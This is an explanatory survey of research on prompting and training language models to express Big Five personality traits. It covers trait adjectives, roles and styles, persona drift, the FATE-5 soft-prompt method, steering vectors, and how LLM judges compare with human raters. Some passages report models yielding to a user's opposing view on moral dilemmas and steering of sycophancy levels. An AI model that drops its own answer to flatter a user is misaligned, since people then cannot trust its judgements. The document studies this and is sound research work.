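Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the tested agent in every dialogue from 1 to 5 on all five traits, with instructions to choose 3 when the evidence was weak. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the English dialogues again as a check, but no people rated any of the dialogues. The two judges' average scores for the 54 versions typically differed by 0.28 points for Neuroticism and 0.57 for Extraversion.

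### How much each part explained

To compare the three parts of the prompt, Nagao and colleagues used omega squared, the share of the variation in a score that a factor explains:

$$\omega^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}} - df \cdot MS_{\text{error}}}{SS_{\text{total}} + MS_{\text{error}}}$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ adds up the squared distances between each dialogue's score and the overall average. $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the same sum after replacing each score with the average for its level of the factor, such as all the dialogues with the emotional style. $MS_{\text{error}}$ measures the random variation in scores among twenty dialogues from the same prompt. Because of this variation, even a factor with no effect would seem to explain a little by chance, so the formula subtracts $MS_{\text{error}}$ times $df$, which is the number of levels minus one for a single factor. An omega squared of 0.41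 means the factor accounts for about 41% of the variation.

For each trait, the researchers compared English dialogues with the matching adjectives to those without any trait adjectives, 360 in total. The last two columns of the table are derived from their published figures. "Combinations" covers cases where the effect of one part depended on another, such as when trait adjectives worked in one role but not another.

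| Trait rated | Trait adjectives | Role | Style | Combinations | Unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The trait adjectives had the largest effect on Neuroticism and Openness, and speaking style had the largest effect on the other three traits. For Conscientiousness, speaking style (emotional or rational) explained about six times as much of the variation as six adjectives describing a conscientious person.

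This comparison is somewhat biased against the trait adjectives, because omega squared depends on which levels the experimenters chose. The two style instructions are opposite extremes, while the trait conditions compare a high pole with no instruction. If GPT-5.2 is fairly organised and kind by default, adjectives for the high pole can add little. Nagao and colleagues tested no low poles, and I expect that including an agent described as careless or cold would have raised the trait's share of the variance considerably. The table does show that "high Conscientiousness" and "high Agreeableness" are weak instructions for this model.

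The judge's instructions also defined traits partly by speaking style, describing a conscientious speaker as one who gives "structured responses" and an agreeable one as empathetic. An agent that speaks as rationally as possible will almost inevitably give structured responses, so part of the style's effect on Conscientiousness comes from how the instructions define the trait.

### Personality from style alone

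Nagao and colleagues print two complete dialogues in which the tested agent, Alice, is given no trait adjectives and simply chats with Mary. Alice's two prompts differ only in speaking style.

With the emotional style, Alice answers Mary's opening question by saying she has been feeling overwhelmed and lonely. Mary asks why, and Alice says she feels invisible at night and is afraid to burden her colleagues. They draft a message to Alice's sister and spend the last few turns on breathing exercises.

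With the rational style, Alice asks what Mary is looking forward to at the weekend or, if she would rather discuss work, what "done" would look like. Mary mentions several urgent tasks. Alice asks for each one's deadline, impact and effort, proposes a formula for ranking them, and adds two checkpoints on Monday to deal with anything that slips. By the end, they have drafted messages to three colleagues, including what Mary will do if nobody replies.

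The rational Alice portrays Conscientiousness better than anything in the PersonalityChat examples, although nobody told the model to be conscientious. She plans and follows up without ever calling herself organised. Mary helped by bringing up a problem that needed organising.

In these dialogues, a "style" instruction can also change much more than wording. GPT-5.2 gave the emotional Alice different worries from the rational one and a different reason for talking to Mary. In the judge's scores for chat dialogues without trait adjectives, the emotional style raised Agreeableness and Neuroticism and lowered Conscientiousness, while the rational style raised Conscientiousness and lowered Extraversion and Openness.

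A speaking style can work against a trait label. In the chat role, agents given the Conscientiousness adjectives scored lower on Conscientiousness when they also had the emotional style. The emotional style did not lower the score of agents playing salespeople or customers, probably because a purchase gives even an emotional speaker an orderly task.

The Japanese dialogues mostly scored close to the English ones, typically differing by 0.30 to 0.50 points depending on the trait. One of the two largest differences was for the emotional chat partner without trait adjectives, who seemed much less neurotic in Japanese. Gemini, the judge, used the same English instructions for both languages, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 wrote a calmer Alice in Japanese or Gemini interpreted her differently.

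### What happens to a trait in a shop

The role alone also changed the model's apparent personality. With no trait adjectives or speaking style specified, the salesperson and the customer scored higher on Conscientiousness and lower on Openness than the chat partner. Buying a microwave calls for attention to budgets and features and offers little opportunity for unusual ideas.

The salesperson role also made agents with different traits more alike. Nagao and colleagues mapped the agents so that versions with similar scores on the five traits lie close together. For salespeople, every trait condition except Neuroticism fell into a fairly tight cluster. Whether the prompt describes a curious person or a kind one, a salesperson has to greet the customer, find out what they need and recommend something. Most of these duties also require a friendly, energetic and reliable manner, so the role already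 produces much of the behavior the adjectives describe. The role doesn't require anxiety, which may be why the anxious salesperson still stood out. The map is exploratory, but the omega squared values for Openness fit the same pattern. When the researchers varied only trait and role, the role explained 42% of the variation in Openness and the adjectives 25%. When they kept the agent in the chat role and varied trait and style, the adjectives explained 73%.

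Nagao and colleagues interpret their results through the interactionist view of personality. On this view, a person's dispositions and situation together produce behavior, so a trait may not look the same everywhere. They draw on the psychologist William Fleeson, who describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Extraverts and introverts can both be quiet or lively, but extraverts are lively more often. Psychologists have also found that people's Big Five traits vary with their role, for instance between work and friendship.

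Under the interactionist view, an open-minded agent can reasonably seem less open-minded when selling microwaves, but not every loss of trait expression is reasonable. Someone more outgoing than a colleague at a party will usually still be somewhat more outgoing at work, even if both are quieter there. A developer would want a trait label to work the same way, so the role may shift every agent's scores as long as agents with the label still differ from those without it.

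Extraversion did well by that standard. In the analysis of trait and role, the adjectives explained 29% of the variation, the role explained 25%, and the combination of the two explained none. The extraverted salesperson therefore differed from an ordinary salesperson about as much as the extraverted chat partner differed from an ordinary chat partner. The combination explained 12% of the variation for Openness and 20% for Conscientiousness, more than either the adjectives or the role alone. A developer who tests one of these two labels in casual chat therefore can't assume it will work as well in a sales role.

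The experiment can't separate the role from its task. A salesperson chatting with a colleague over lunch has the same role but isn't trying to sell a microwave, and might express the trait adjectives much more clearly. Nagao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they tested only one kind of shop.

### Why Neuroticism was the strongest trait

In PersonalityChat, annotators saw no difference in Neuroticism in nearly half of the pairs. Here, though, Neuroticism changed more with the prompt than any other trait did. With the Neuroticism adjectives, every chat dialogue scored 5 out of 5, including those where the agent had instructions to be as rational as possible.

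The model or the prompt could explain the difference in results. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than BART-large, and its prompt described the trait as "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying" instead of only naming it.

Adjectives alone are not enough, though. Yamamoto and Komatani also used adjectives, with a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the correlation between the Neuroticism setting and people's ratings was only .09, compared with .39 for Agreeableness. In a later version of their experiment, which merged traits, the correlation for Neuroticism was .14 in text and .28 when the agent spoke aloud with hesitation sounds and an uneven pace.

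Yamamoto and Komatani's experiment used an older model and human raters. It also kept the user's lines fixed, so the user could not react to an anxious remark as the partner could in Nagao and colleagues' dialogues. In the dialogue with the emotional Alice, for example, Mary's sympathetic questions soon make Alice's distress the only subject. Such reactions could explain a good part of the contrast between the two studies, but nobody has tested their effect separately.

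Another possible explanation is that the model's default manner is calm, which leaves a label for high Neuroticism plenty of room to change it. *PTCBENCH* (2026), which tests how stable models' traits are across situations, found consistently low Neuroticism under neutral conditions. However, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) used a different set of questionnaires and found high Neuroticism in almost all the models it tested.

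Such self-reports are a poor guide to how much a label can change a model's conversation. Models without a label also tend to rate themselves high on Openness, yet the Openness adjectives worked very well in the chat role. Neuroticism probably ranked first within this experiment partly because it is far from the default. That distance can't explain the contrast with PersonalityChat, where the default was just as cheerful.

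Scores at the top of the scale may make the effect look stronger than it is. If every anxious chat partner scores 5, their scores don't vary, which reduces the unexplained variation and raises omega squared. A score of 5 also can't distinguish a worried speaker from a caricature who panics about everything.

Naming the trait could also have helped. Unlike Lotfi and colleagues, the researchers did not tell the agent to avoid stating its traits. Anxious people do say things like "I'm worried about this", so a judge has good reason to count such a line as evidence of the trait. The paper includes no dialogue with the Neuroticism adjectives, so readers can't check how subtle the portrayal was.

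Most plausibly, a capable model followed an explicit description of a speaking style very different from its own, and the scoring exaggerated how cleanly it did so. A test with human raters and several levels of Neuroticism would show how much of the effect remains.

### Whether the trait lasts

Ten turns are also too few to show whether an agent keeps its personality. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested this over more than 100 rounds, each with one user message and one reply. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

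At ten points in each conversation, the researchers asked the model questions from a Big Five interview, and another model scored the answers. As the conversations went on, the scores moved away from the character's traits and towards the scores of the same model without a character. The wording changed in the same direction. By the end of the conversations, the characters' replies had 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished them from the model's default replies. All the conversations were well within the amount of text the models could process, so the character description was still available to them.

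The decline was faster when the user wanted help. In those conversations, the judge's ratings of how well the model played its character were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews the drop became significant only in the final rounds. This matches the electronics shop result, where a task also competed with the trait. The decline is a problem for anyone who wants a tutor or an assistant with a distinct personality, although larger models kept to their characters better than smaller ones.

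Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues found a decline much sooner in *Stable Personas* (2026). They told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD, whose distractibility and unfinished tasks partly resemble low Conscientiousness. Each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner. At three points, it filled in a questionnaire about itself, and three LLM judges rated the conversation so far on a matching scale from 0 to 36. These are the averages:

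| Measure | After 6 turns | After 12 turns | After 18 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report, high ADHD | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Judges' rating, high ADHD | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Judges' rating, no persona | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The models' self-descriptions stayed the same throughout, but their conversation moved about a quarter of the way back to the default. GPT-5.1's score fell most, by 5.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell least, by 1.6. The judges reread the earlier turns each time, so scores for the later turns alone may have fallen more steeply than the averages. Part of the drop could also have occurred because the conversation moved to subjects that gave the agent less opportunity to seem distracted.

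Speaking styles can fade too. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a sarcastic persona's score for negative emotion fell over 100 turns by 2.9 points with a GPT model, 2.8 with a DeepSeek model, and less than 0.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A persona told to be cold used more empathic language as the conversation went on.

Traits can also hold steady, however. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated story worlds. The match between their traits and the character descriptions averaged 87 or more out of 100, with no typical downward trend. A story keeps giving the character situations to react to, much as an interview about the character does, whereas a request for a recipe gives the model good reason to answer as usual.

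Where the conversation offers no such support, a developer can repeat the instructions. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models, again with ADHD personas. Repeating the full persona description reduced the drift by 35% to 38%, and a general reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method reduced it by 87%. In this method, another model compared the agent's recent behavior with its behavior at the start, then wrote a few sentences about what to correct in the next reply.

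That last figure makes the correction look somewhat more effective than it is, because the correcting model saw the agent's scores on the same 18 questions used to measure drift. Still, the result resembles what Oraby and colleagues found with restaurant descriptions, where a list of specific stylistic choices worked better than a one-word personality label. An agent seems to keep a trait better when it is told which behavior is missing than when it is given its personality description again.

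## FATE-5: graded traits and the cost in naturalness

Labels of "high" and "low" give a developer only two settings per trait, which is too coarse for a game character who should be slightly shyer than another. In October 2026, Cho, Kim and Cheong published *FATE-5*, a method for finer control. It takes a score from 0 to 100 for each of the Big Five traits and tries to make a model's conversation match all five. The researchers had noticed that methods that expressed traits strongly tended to make dialogue less natural, and they wanted to avoid this.

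### Direction and size

A score can fail in a way that a label of "high" or "low" cannot. Suppose a developer requests Extraversion levels of 0, 50 and 100, and a test puts the resulting characters at 45, 50 and 55. The results rise with the requests, so the correlation is a perfect 1, but the three characters are almost equally outgoing. The root mean square error (RMSE) also takes the size of the trait into account:

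$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{b}_i - b_i)^2}$$

Here $b_i$ is the requested score and $\hat{b}_i$ is the measured one. For these three characters the error is 36.7 points. A model that always scored 50 regardless of the request would have an error of 40.8, which is not much worse.

Serapio-García and colleagues found this pattern with their nine worded levels. In eleven of twelve models, questionnaire scores closely followed the order of the levels. Moving from the lowest level to the highest should ideally change a score by 4 points on the five-point scale. The change was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, but about 2 points at best for the smallest models. The range shrank further when the prompt set all five traits at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's Agreeableness score ran from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, and from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

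Activation steering has a similar problem because its multiplier $\alpha$ has no natural unit. In *PERSONA*, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised a judge's rating of carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100, but the same setting raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 12.6.

One solution is to measure the effect of each strength beforehand. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, steered three small models at a range of strengths, had an LLM judge score the replies, and plotted score against strength for each trait. To get a sycophancy score of 60, they used the strength that had produced 60. On new questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 for targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80.

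Across seven traits, average scores missed the requested scores by about 5 or 6 points. However, a third of the requests fell outside the range the models could reach. Optimism had only one reachable level in each model, probably because the models were already optimistic and the method could only add to a trait. The 5-to-6-point error is for averages over many replies, so a single reply can be much further off.

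### How FATE-5 learns a profile

FATE-5 learns the meaning of the scores during training. A language model first converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. FATE-5 adds an encoder, a small network that turns the five scores into 64 such vectors and places them before the conversation. This "soft prompt" acts like an opening instruction, but its vectors don't have to correspond to words. This stage of training changes only the encoder's weights, not the language model's.

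The training data contains about 46,000 replies with trait scores. Roughly 30,000 come from BIG5-CHAT, with one trait set high or low and the others neutral. The rest are Reddit comments by users whose Big Five scores are known, which supply the intermediate levels. The dialogue loss has the same form as PersonalityChat's, with the list of five scores $b$ in place of the labels and no persona facts:

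$$L_{\text{dial}} = -\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid b, x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the reply. In most replies, the scores probably don't help much in predicting the next token.

The researchers therefore added a second loss based on questionnaires, where the scores determine the entire answer. They drew random profiles and calculated how a person with each profile would rate a statement from 1 to 5. For a trait score $b$, the answer is $1 + 4b/100$, rounded to a whole number. For a statement describing the opposite pole, it is $5 - 4b/100$. A character with an Extraversion score of 80 should thus rate "is talkative" a 4 and "tends to be quiet" a 2. With $q_j$ for a statement and $\tilde{a}_j$ for the calculated answer, the questionnaire loss is

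$$L_{\text{surv}} = -\sum_j \log p(\tilde{a}_j \mid b, q_j)$$

This loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the calculated digits. After a short warm-up on dialogue alone, the encoder learns to lower $0.6\,L_{\text{dial}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{surv}}$.

### Restoring natural speech

The soft prompt made the model's replies less natural. To repair this, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small add-on to the language model using DPO, the preference method that Li and colleagues had used with BIG5-CHAT. The model wrote five candidate replies for each of 200 random profiles. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated the naturalness $\nu$ of each reply and guessed the speaker's five scores $\hat{b}$. Each reply then received the reward

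$$r = \nu - \lambda \cdot \text{RMSE}(\hat{b}, b)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1. The candidate with the highest reward became the preferred example, and the one with the lowest became the rejected example.

Suppose the target is 90 for Extraversion and 50 for everything else, and the judge estimates the other four traits correctly for two candidate replies. The first reply has a naturalness of 75 and an estimated Extraversion of 70. Its error is $\sqrt{20^2/5} \approx 8.9$, so with $\lambda = 1$ its reward is 66.1. The second has a naturalness of 100 but an estimated Extraversion of 40. Its error is $\sqrt{50^2/5} \approx 22.4$ and its reward is 77.6, so it gets the higher reward even though it sounds slightly introverted. If $\lambda$ were 2, the rewards would be 57.1 and 55.3, and the more extraverted reply would score higher. $\lambda$ therefore sets how much naturalness is traded for a closer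 match to the profile.

### The rival methods

The researchers compared FATE-5 with three methods that change the model's internals and with numeric prompts from Big5-Scaler, which Cho and Cheong (2025) introduced in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*. A Big5-Scaler prompt defines each trait, describes the behaviour that goes with it, and gives a number.

Big5-Scaler had moved traits in the right direction more reliably than by the right amount. Questionnaire scores rose steadily with the number in the prompt, with correlations mostly above .85. But when the prompts contained the scores of 17 real people, the agents' answers missed those scores by about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.0 for random scores. Numbers out of 10 also gave more accurate results than numbers out of 100. A model's training data probably contains many more descriptions of "very" or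 "fairly" outgoing people than of people with an Extraversion of 73.

The steering-vector method adds a direction for each trait to the activations, scaled by the target score. PsychAdapter, by Vu and colleagues, uses a trained module that converts the scores into vectors and adds them inside the model's layers. DPG, from *Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models* (2024), trains one network to generate small changes to another network's weights for each profile.

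The DPG experiments also show that a model can easily neglect numbers in a prompt. When GPT-4 received a new profile together with a known character's name and sample lines, its replies were a distance of 6.2 from the profile, compared with about 7.1 for guessing. Without the character's details, the distance fell to 4.5. GPT-4 apparently followed the familiar character more than the scores, much as persona facts competed with trait sentences in Su and colleagues' experiment.

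The researchers rebuilt the three internal methods because no official version supported their setup. Their steering vectors, for example, act on the middle half of the layers, whereas *PERSONA* steers a single layer. PsychAdapter and DPG were trained on the same dialogues as FATE-5, but without the questionnaire loss. The results are therefore better evidence about these versions than about the original methods.

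### Which agent has more of the trait?

In the dialogue test, two agents with separate random profiles talked for ten turns. Each topic gave one trait a chance to show, such as a stressful deadline for Neuroticism or daily habits for Conscientiousness. Evaluators then chose the agent with more of that trait, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also rated the dialogue's naturalness from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to a range of 0 to 100.

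Three LLM judges rated 100 dialogues per method on each of three models. For Llama-3-8B, 59 crowdworkers also rated ten of the dialogues from each method. The crowdworkers saw a description of the trait, such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic", without its name. These are the Llama-3-8B results:

| Method | Accuracy, people | Naturalness, people | Accuracy, LLM judges | Naturalness, LLM judges |
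| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 | 63.7% | 39.4 |
| Steering vectors | 78.5% | 20.2 | 77.3% | 2.6 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2% | 53.6 | 77.0% | 14.7 |
| DPG | 69.9% | 66.2 | 66.7% | 33.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 75.3% | 43.0 |

The trade-off is clearest with the steering vectors. People recognised the traits about as often as with FATE-5, but rated the dialogues only 1.8 on average on the original five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for FATE-5 and 4.0 for the prompt.

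The table reports steering at only one strength, though, and a weaker setting might have kept much of the accuracy with less damage to naturalness. Other researchers set explicit limits to avoid such damage. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) excludes any setting that raises perplexity by more than half. Jin and colleagues looked for the strongest trait expression at which replies stayed intelligible. Cho, Kim and Cheong only ruled out settings that produced degenerate text. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against naturalness at several strengths for every method.

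Plain prompting comes surprisingly close to FATE-5. In the human evaluation, it was 5.4 points less accurate and 6.6 points more natural. Each dialogue's average is fairly reliable because it comes from about twenty ratings, but each method had only ten dialogues. If the raters of one dialogue had been unanimous instead of evenly split, the method's accuracy would have changed by 5 points. The human results are therefore good evidence that FATE-5 is more natural than this version of steering, but not that it expresses traits better than a prompt.

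FATE-5's advantage over prompting was larger with LLM judges, and its size depended on the model. On OLMo-2-13B, prompting was 51.3% accurate, no better than guessing, while FATE-5 was 72.7% accurate and also more natural. On Gemma-2-9B, FATE-5 was 11 points more accurate than prompting but 15 points less natural.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. A separate test on Llama-3-8B used a simpler prompt with lines like "Openness: 75/100 (high)" and a few adjectives. It reached 69.0% accuracy and a naturalness of 46.2, beating Big5-Scaler on both measures and FATE-5 on naturalness.

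Other comparisons also favour prompts. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, asked for ten degrees of qualities such as anger and formality. They found prompting at least about as good as changing a model's internal activations. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), prompts with a few examples expressed traits more accurately than added vectors or fine-tuning. A well-written prompt is therefore worth trying before training an encoder, especially with a model that already follows instructions well.

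### Why the LLM judges were harsher

The LLM judges' naturalness scores averaged 30 points lower than people's across the five methods, which is more than a full step on the five-point scale. But the judges and people mostly agreed about which dialogues were more natural, and their scores correlated at .84 across the 50 dialogues that both rated.

Research on human examiners has long distinguished whether raters rank work in the same order from how harshly they score it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) explains that raters who track quality equally well can still differ in severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found systematic differences in severity between nine language models and people who rated hate speech.

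But LLM judges are sometimes more lenient than human raters. In *StoryMI* (2026), a project that generates therapy conversations, they gave uniformly high scores while human experts rated some models' dialogues as much less natural. FATE-5 used crowdworkers instead of experts, and this difference can greatly affect how closely a judge agrees with human raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from experts and crowdworkers. The correlations were between .43 and .61 with the experts, but at most .07 with the crowdworkers.

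The gap in the FATE-5 results could come from strict judges, lenient crowdworkers or both. Crowdworkers may also have accepted slightly odd chats as ordinary online conversation, while the judges looked for flaws. Nobody has tested these explanations on the FATE-5 dialogues.

The claim that FATE-5 is more natural than prompting on Llama-3-8B depends on who does the rating. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose judges scored 0.21 points lower than people, argues that harsh judges don't distort comparisons if they are equally harsh on every method. In the FATE-5 results, however, judges scored the prompt 35 points lower than people did and FATE-5 25 points lower, so judges rated FATE-5 above the prompt and people rated it below. Some of the difference between those gaps may be chance, because people rated only a tenth of the dialogues.

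### How close the questionnaire scores came

The researchers also tested whether the models could report their target profiles on two questionnaires not used in training. The table gives the RMSE over 25 random profiles.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric prompt | 20.7 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| Steering vectors | 28.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 28.8 | 39.8 | 27.3 |
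| DPG | 28.5 | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| Always answering 50 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

FATE-5 recovered the profiles far more accurately than the other methods, with scores that correlated with the targets at .97 or higher, but it was also the only method trained to answer questionnaires. One of the two test questionnaires, the BFI-2, is a revision of one used in training, so its statements were partly familiar. The result is strong evidence that the encoder preserves the five trait scores and that the model can report them when the statements are worded differently, but it isn't independent evidence that a character with an Extraversion of 60 talks differently from one with 80.

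A model can talk in a way that fits a trait without describing itself that way, and the steering vectors show this especially clearly. On Llama-3-8B, their questionnaire error was about the same as the error from always answering 50, yet people recognised the traits in 78.5% of judgements.

### Removing the questionnaire loss

The researchers removed or replaced parts of FATE-5 one at a time on Llama-3-8B to find out which ones mattered, and the LLM judges rated the results.

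| Version | Accuracy | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 |
| Without the questionnaire loss | 51.3% | 34.2 |
| Without preference training | 71.3% | 37.5 |
| Simpler numeric prompt instead of the encoder | 60.0% | 48.8 |
| Same prompt, no preference training | 69.0% | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies instead of DPO | 69.7% | 41.3 |
| No trait term in the reward ($\lambda = 0$) | 62.7% | 19.4 |
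| Double trait term ($\lambda = 2$) | 78.7% | 32.5 |

With a sample of 100 dialogues, accuracy can easily shift by 4 points by chance, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The 24-point drop without the questionnaire loss is too large to be explained by chance. After training on dialogue alone, the judges could not tell which agent had more of the trait, even though the preference training still rewarded matching the profile.

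The result suggests that learning to describe itself by the trait helped the model show it in conversation, even though the questionnaire training never included a reply to another speaker. Self-reports often don't match behaviour.

But the questionnaire loss may have helped because it made the encoder preserve the trait scores, rather than because it involved self-description. A reply about weekend plans depends little on whether Extraversion is 40 or 70, whereas a questionnaire answer depends directly on it. The questionnaire loss also covers the whole range of scores, while most of the training dialogues contain only extremes. Any other task that required the encoder to preserve the scores, such as predicting how the character's friends would rate the character, might have worked as well. Comparing the two tasks would show whether self-description has a special effect.

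The questionnaire loss is also not necessary for every method. Without it, steering vectors and PsychAdapter reached 77% accuracy with the same judges. The loss seems to solve a problem specific to a soft prompt trained mostly on ordinary replies.

In the ablation, replacing the simpler numeric prompt with the encoder lowered naturalness from 46.2 to 37.5 before any preference training. Preference training then restored 5.5 of the 8.7 points lost. Doubling the trait term in the reward lowered naturalness again and raised accuracy slightly, as expected from the reward formula.

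Naturalness fell by more than half without the trait term, although removing the term should have favoured it. The judge rated naturalness on a five-point scale, so all five candidates for a profile often tied, leaving no preferred reply. Only 37 of the 200 profiles produced a usable pair, compared with 198 in the full version. The model trained on those pairs wrote replies about a third as long. The coarse rating scale explains this failure better than a conflict between traits and natural speech does.

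### Close targets and helpful topics

The random profiles make the accuracy figures hard to interpret. If two targets are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, they will be less than 20 points apart in 36% of dialogues. A reader who was always right about larger differences and guessed on the rest would reach only 82%, so scores near 78% may be close to the practical limit. Reporting accuracy separately for near and distant targets could have settled this.

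Random profiles also have an advantage over the comparisons in PersonalityChat because each agent's five scores are independent. The more extraverted agent is not systematically the more agreeable one, so a reader who relied on general friendliness would sometimes choose wrongly. But the published accuracy is an average over all five traits, so it could hide a weak result for Conscientiousness, the trait that readers of PersonalityChat found hardest to recognise.

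The topics probably made the traits easier to notice than they would be in ordinary use. An anxious character can easily show anxiety in a conversation about a deadline, but has much less chance to when a user asks for a recipe. All three models date from 2024 and have between 8 and 13 billion parameters. A current model might follow a numeric prompt much better, so an encoder might add less. Readers chose which agent had more of a trait but never estimated its level, so the finer steps of the 0–100 scale remain untested in conversation.

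## Trait prompts, self-description and choices

FATE-5's questionnaire training improved both the model's description of itself and its conversation. But a model can describe itself as agreeable, and even sound agreeable, without choosing as an agreeable person would. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that trait prompts easily changed how models described themselves but had little effect on their choices in moral dilemmas and a card game. In other studies, similar prompts often did change the choices of agents bargaining over a price or playing a cooperation game, in some cases from frequent cooperation to none.

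### How alignment training changed the default

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through alignment training, in which they fine-tune it on good answers and often reward it for answers that people prefer. To see how this affects self-reports, Han and colleagues gave two questionnaires to six open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and to the aligned version of each. One questionnaire covered the Big Five traits, and the other covered self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Each model answered every statement 27 times, with small changes to the system prompt and the randomness of its output.

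Han and colleagues found that the aligned models described themselves as more open (by about 1.5 standard deviations), more agreeable (by about 0.5) and less neurotic (by about 1). Extraversion and Conscientiousness did not change significantly. The aligned models' answers also varied less from run to run for every trait except Agreeableness.

Current assistants still have this profile. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a questionnaire. GPT-5's answers gave it scores of 4.27 out of 5 for Agreeableness and 2.11 for Neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.66 and 3.04. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o scored almost the same as GPT-5 on both traits.

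Alignment training rewards pleasant answers such as "I am considerate", so it could have shifted these questionnaire scores without making the models behave more kindly or calmly.

### Whether self-reports predict choices

To compare self-reports with behaviour, Han and colleagues used 12 aligned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 405B. They adapted four tasks from psychology, which gave five measures:

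| Behaviour | What the model has to do | Permitted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-taking | decide how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | a number from 0 to 32 |
| Stereotyping | assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | a group for each word |
| Overconfidence | answer a factual question and rate its confidence | one word and a number |
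| Inconsistency | rate its confidence in the same answer again | a number |
| Yielding to a user | answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user takes the opposite view | "yes" or "no" each time |

For each trait and behaviour, the researchers looked up how the two are related in people. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. They then tested whether each model's self-reports were related to its behaviour in the same way. About 24% of the associations were significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

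Twelve models, six traits (the Big Five and self-regulation) and five measures gave 360 possible associations, of which roughly 85 were significant. Chance would produce about 18 at the usual threshold. The self-reports therefore had some relation to behaviour, but a developer could not use it, because a model that rated itself as more extraverted might take more risks or fewer. The share of significant associations that ran in the same direction as in humans was highest for Agreeableness, at 75%, and lowest for Neuroticism, at 30%.

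Han and colleagues were unlikely to find a clear result because they analysed each model separately, and so compared runs of one model whose self-description barely changed. A similar study of people would give one person the same questionnaire 27 times and check whether they took more risks whenever their Extraversion score was slightly higher. The human findings instead compare different people, whose scores vary much more.

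Contreras compared different models, and their self-reports still barely matched human ratings. The questionnaire asked about habits of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, so human trait vocabulary does not explain the mismatch either. The strongest correlation was .40, for verbosity, and with only 25 models it could be due to chance. The correlation was −.14 for guardedness, which human raters judged most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

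Another possible explanation is that the Big Five are too broad to predict a particular choice. Even in people, correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed .20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 11 models, most of them newer, two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, and the other covered the task itself, for instance whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game.

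When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific answers correlated with behaviour at .67 for honesty, .47 for yielding and .22 for the card game. The strongest Big Five correlations for these tasks were about .06 or .07. Only three of 88 Big Five associations were significant, no more than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

However, the link between intentions and yielding disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. When they shared a conversation, the model had apparently kept its behaviour consistent with an answer it could still read. For stereotyping, behaviour was almost the same in both setups and the link remained, but it was negative. When models reported a stronger intention to sort the words without bias, their answers were more stereotyped.

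### An agreeable persona and a moral dilemma

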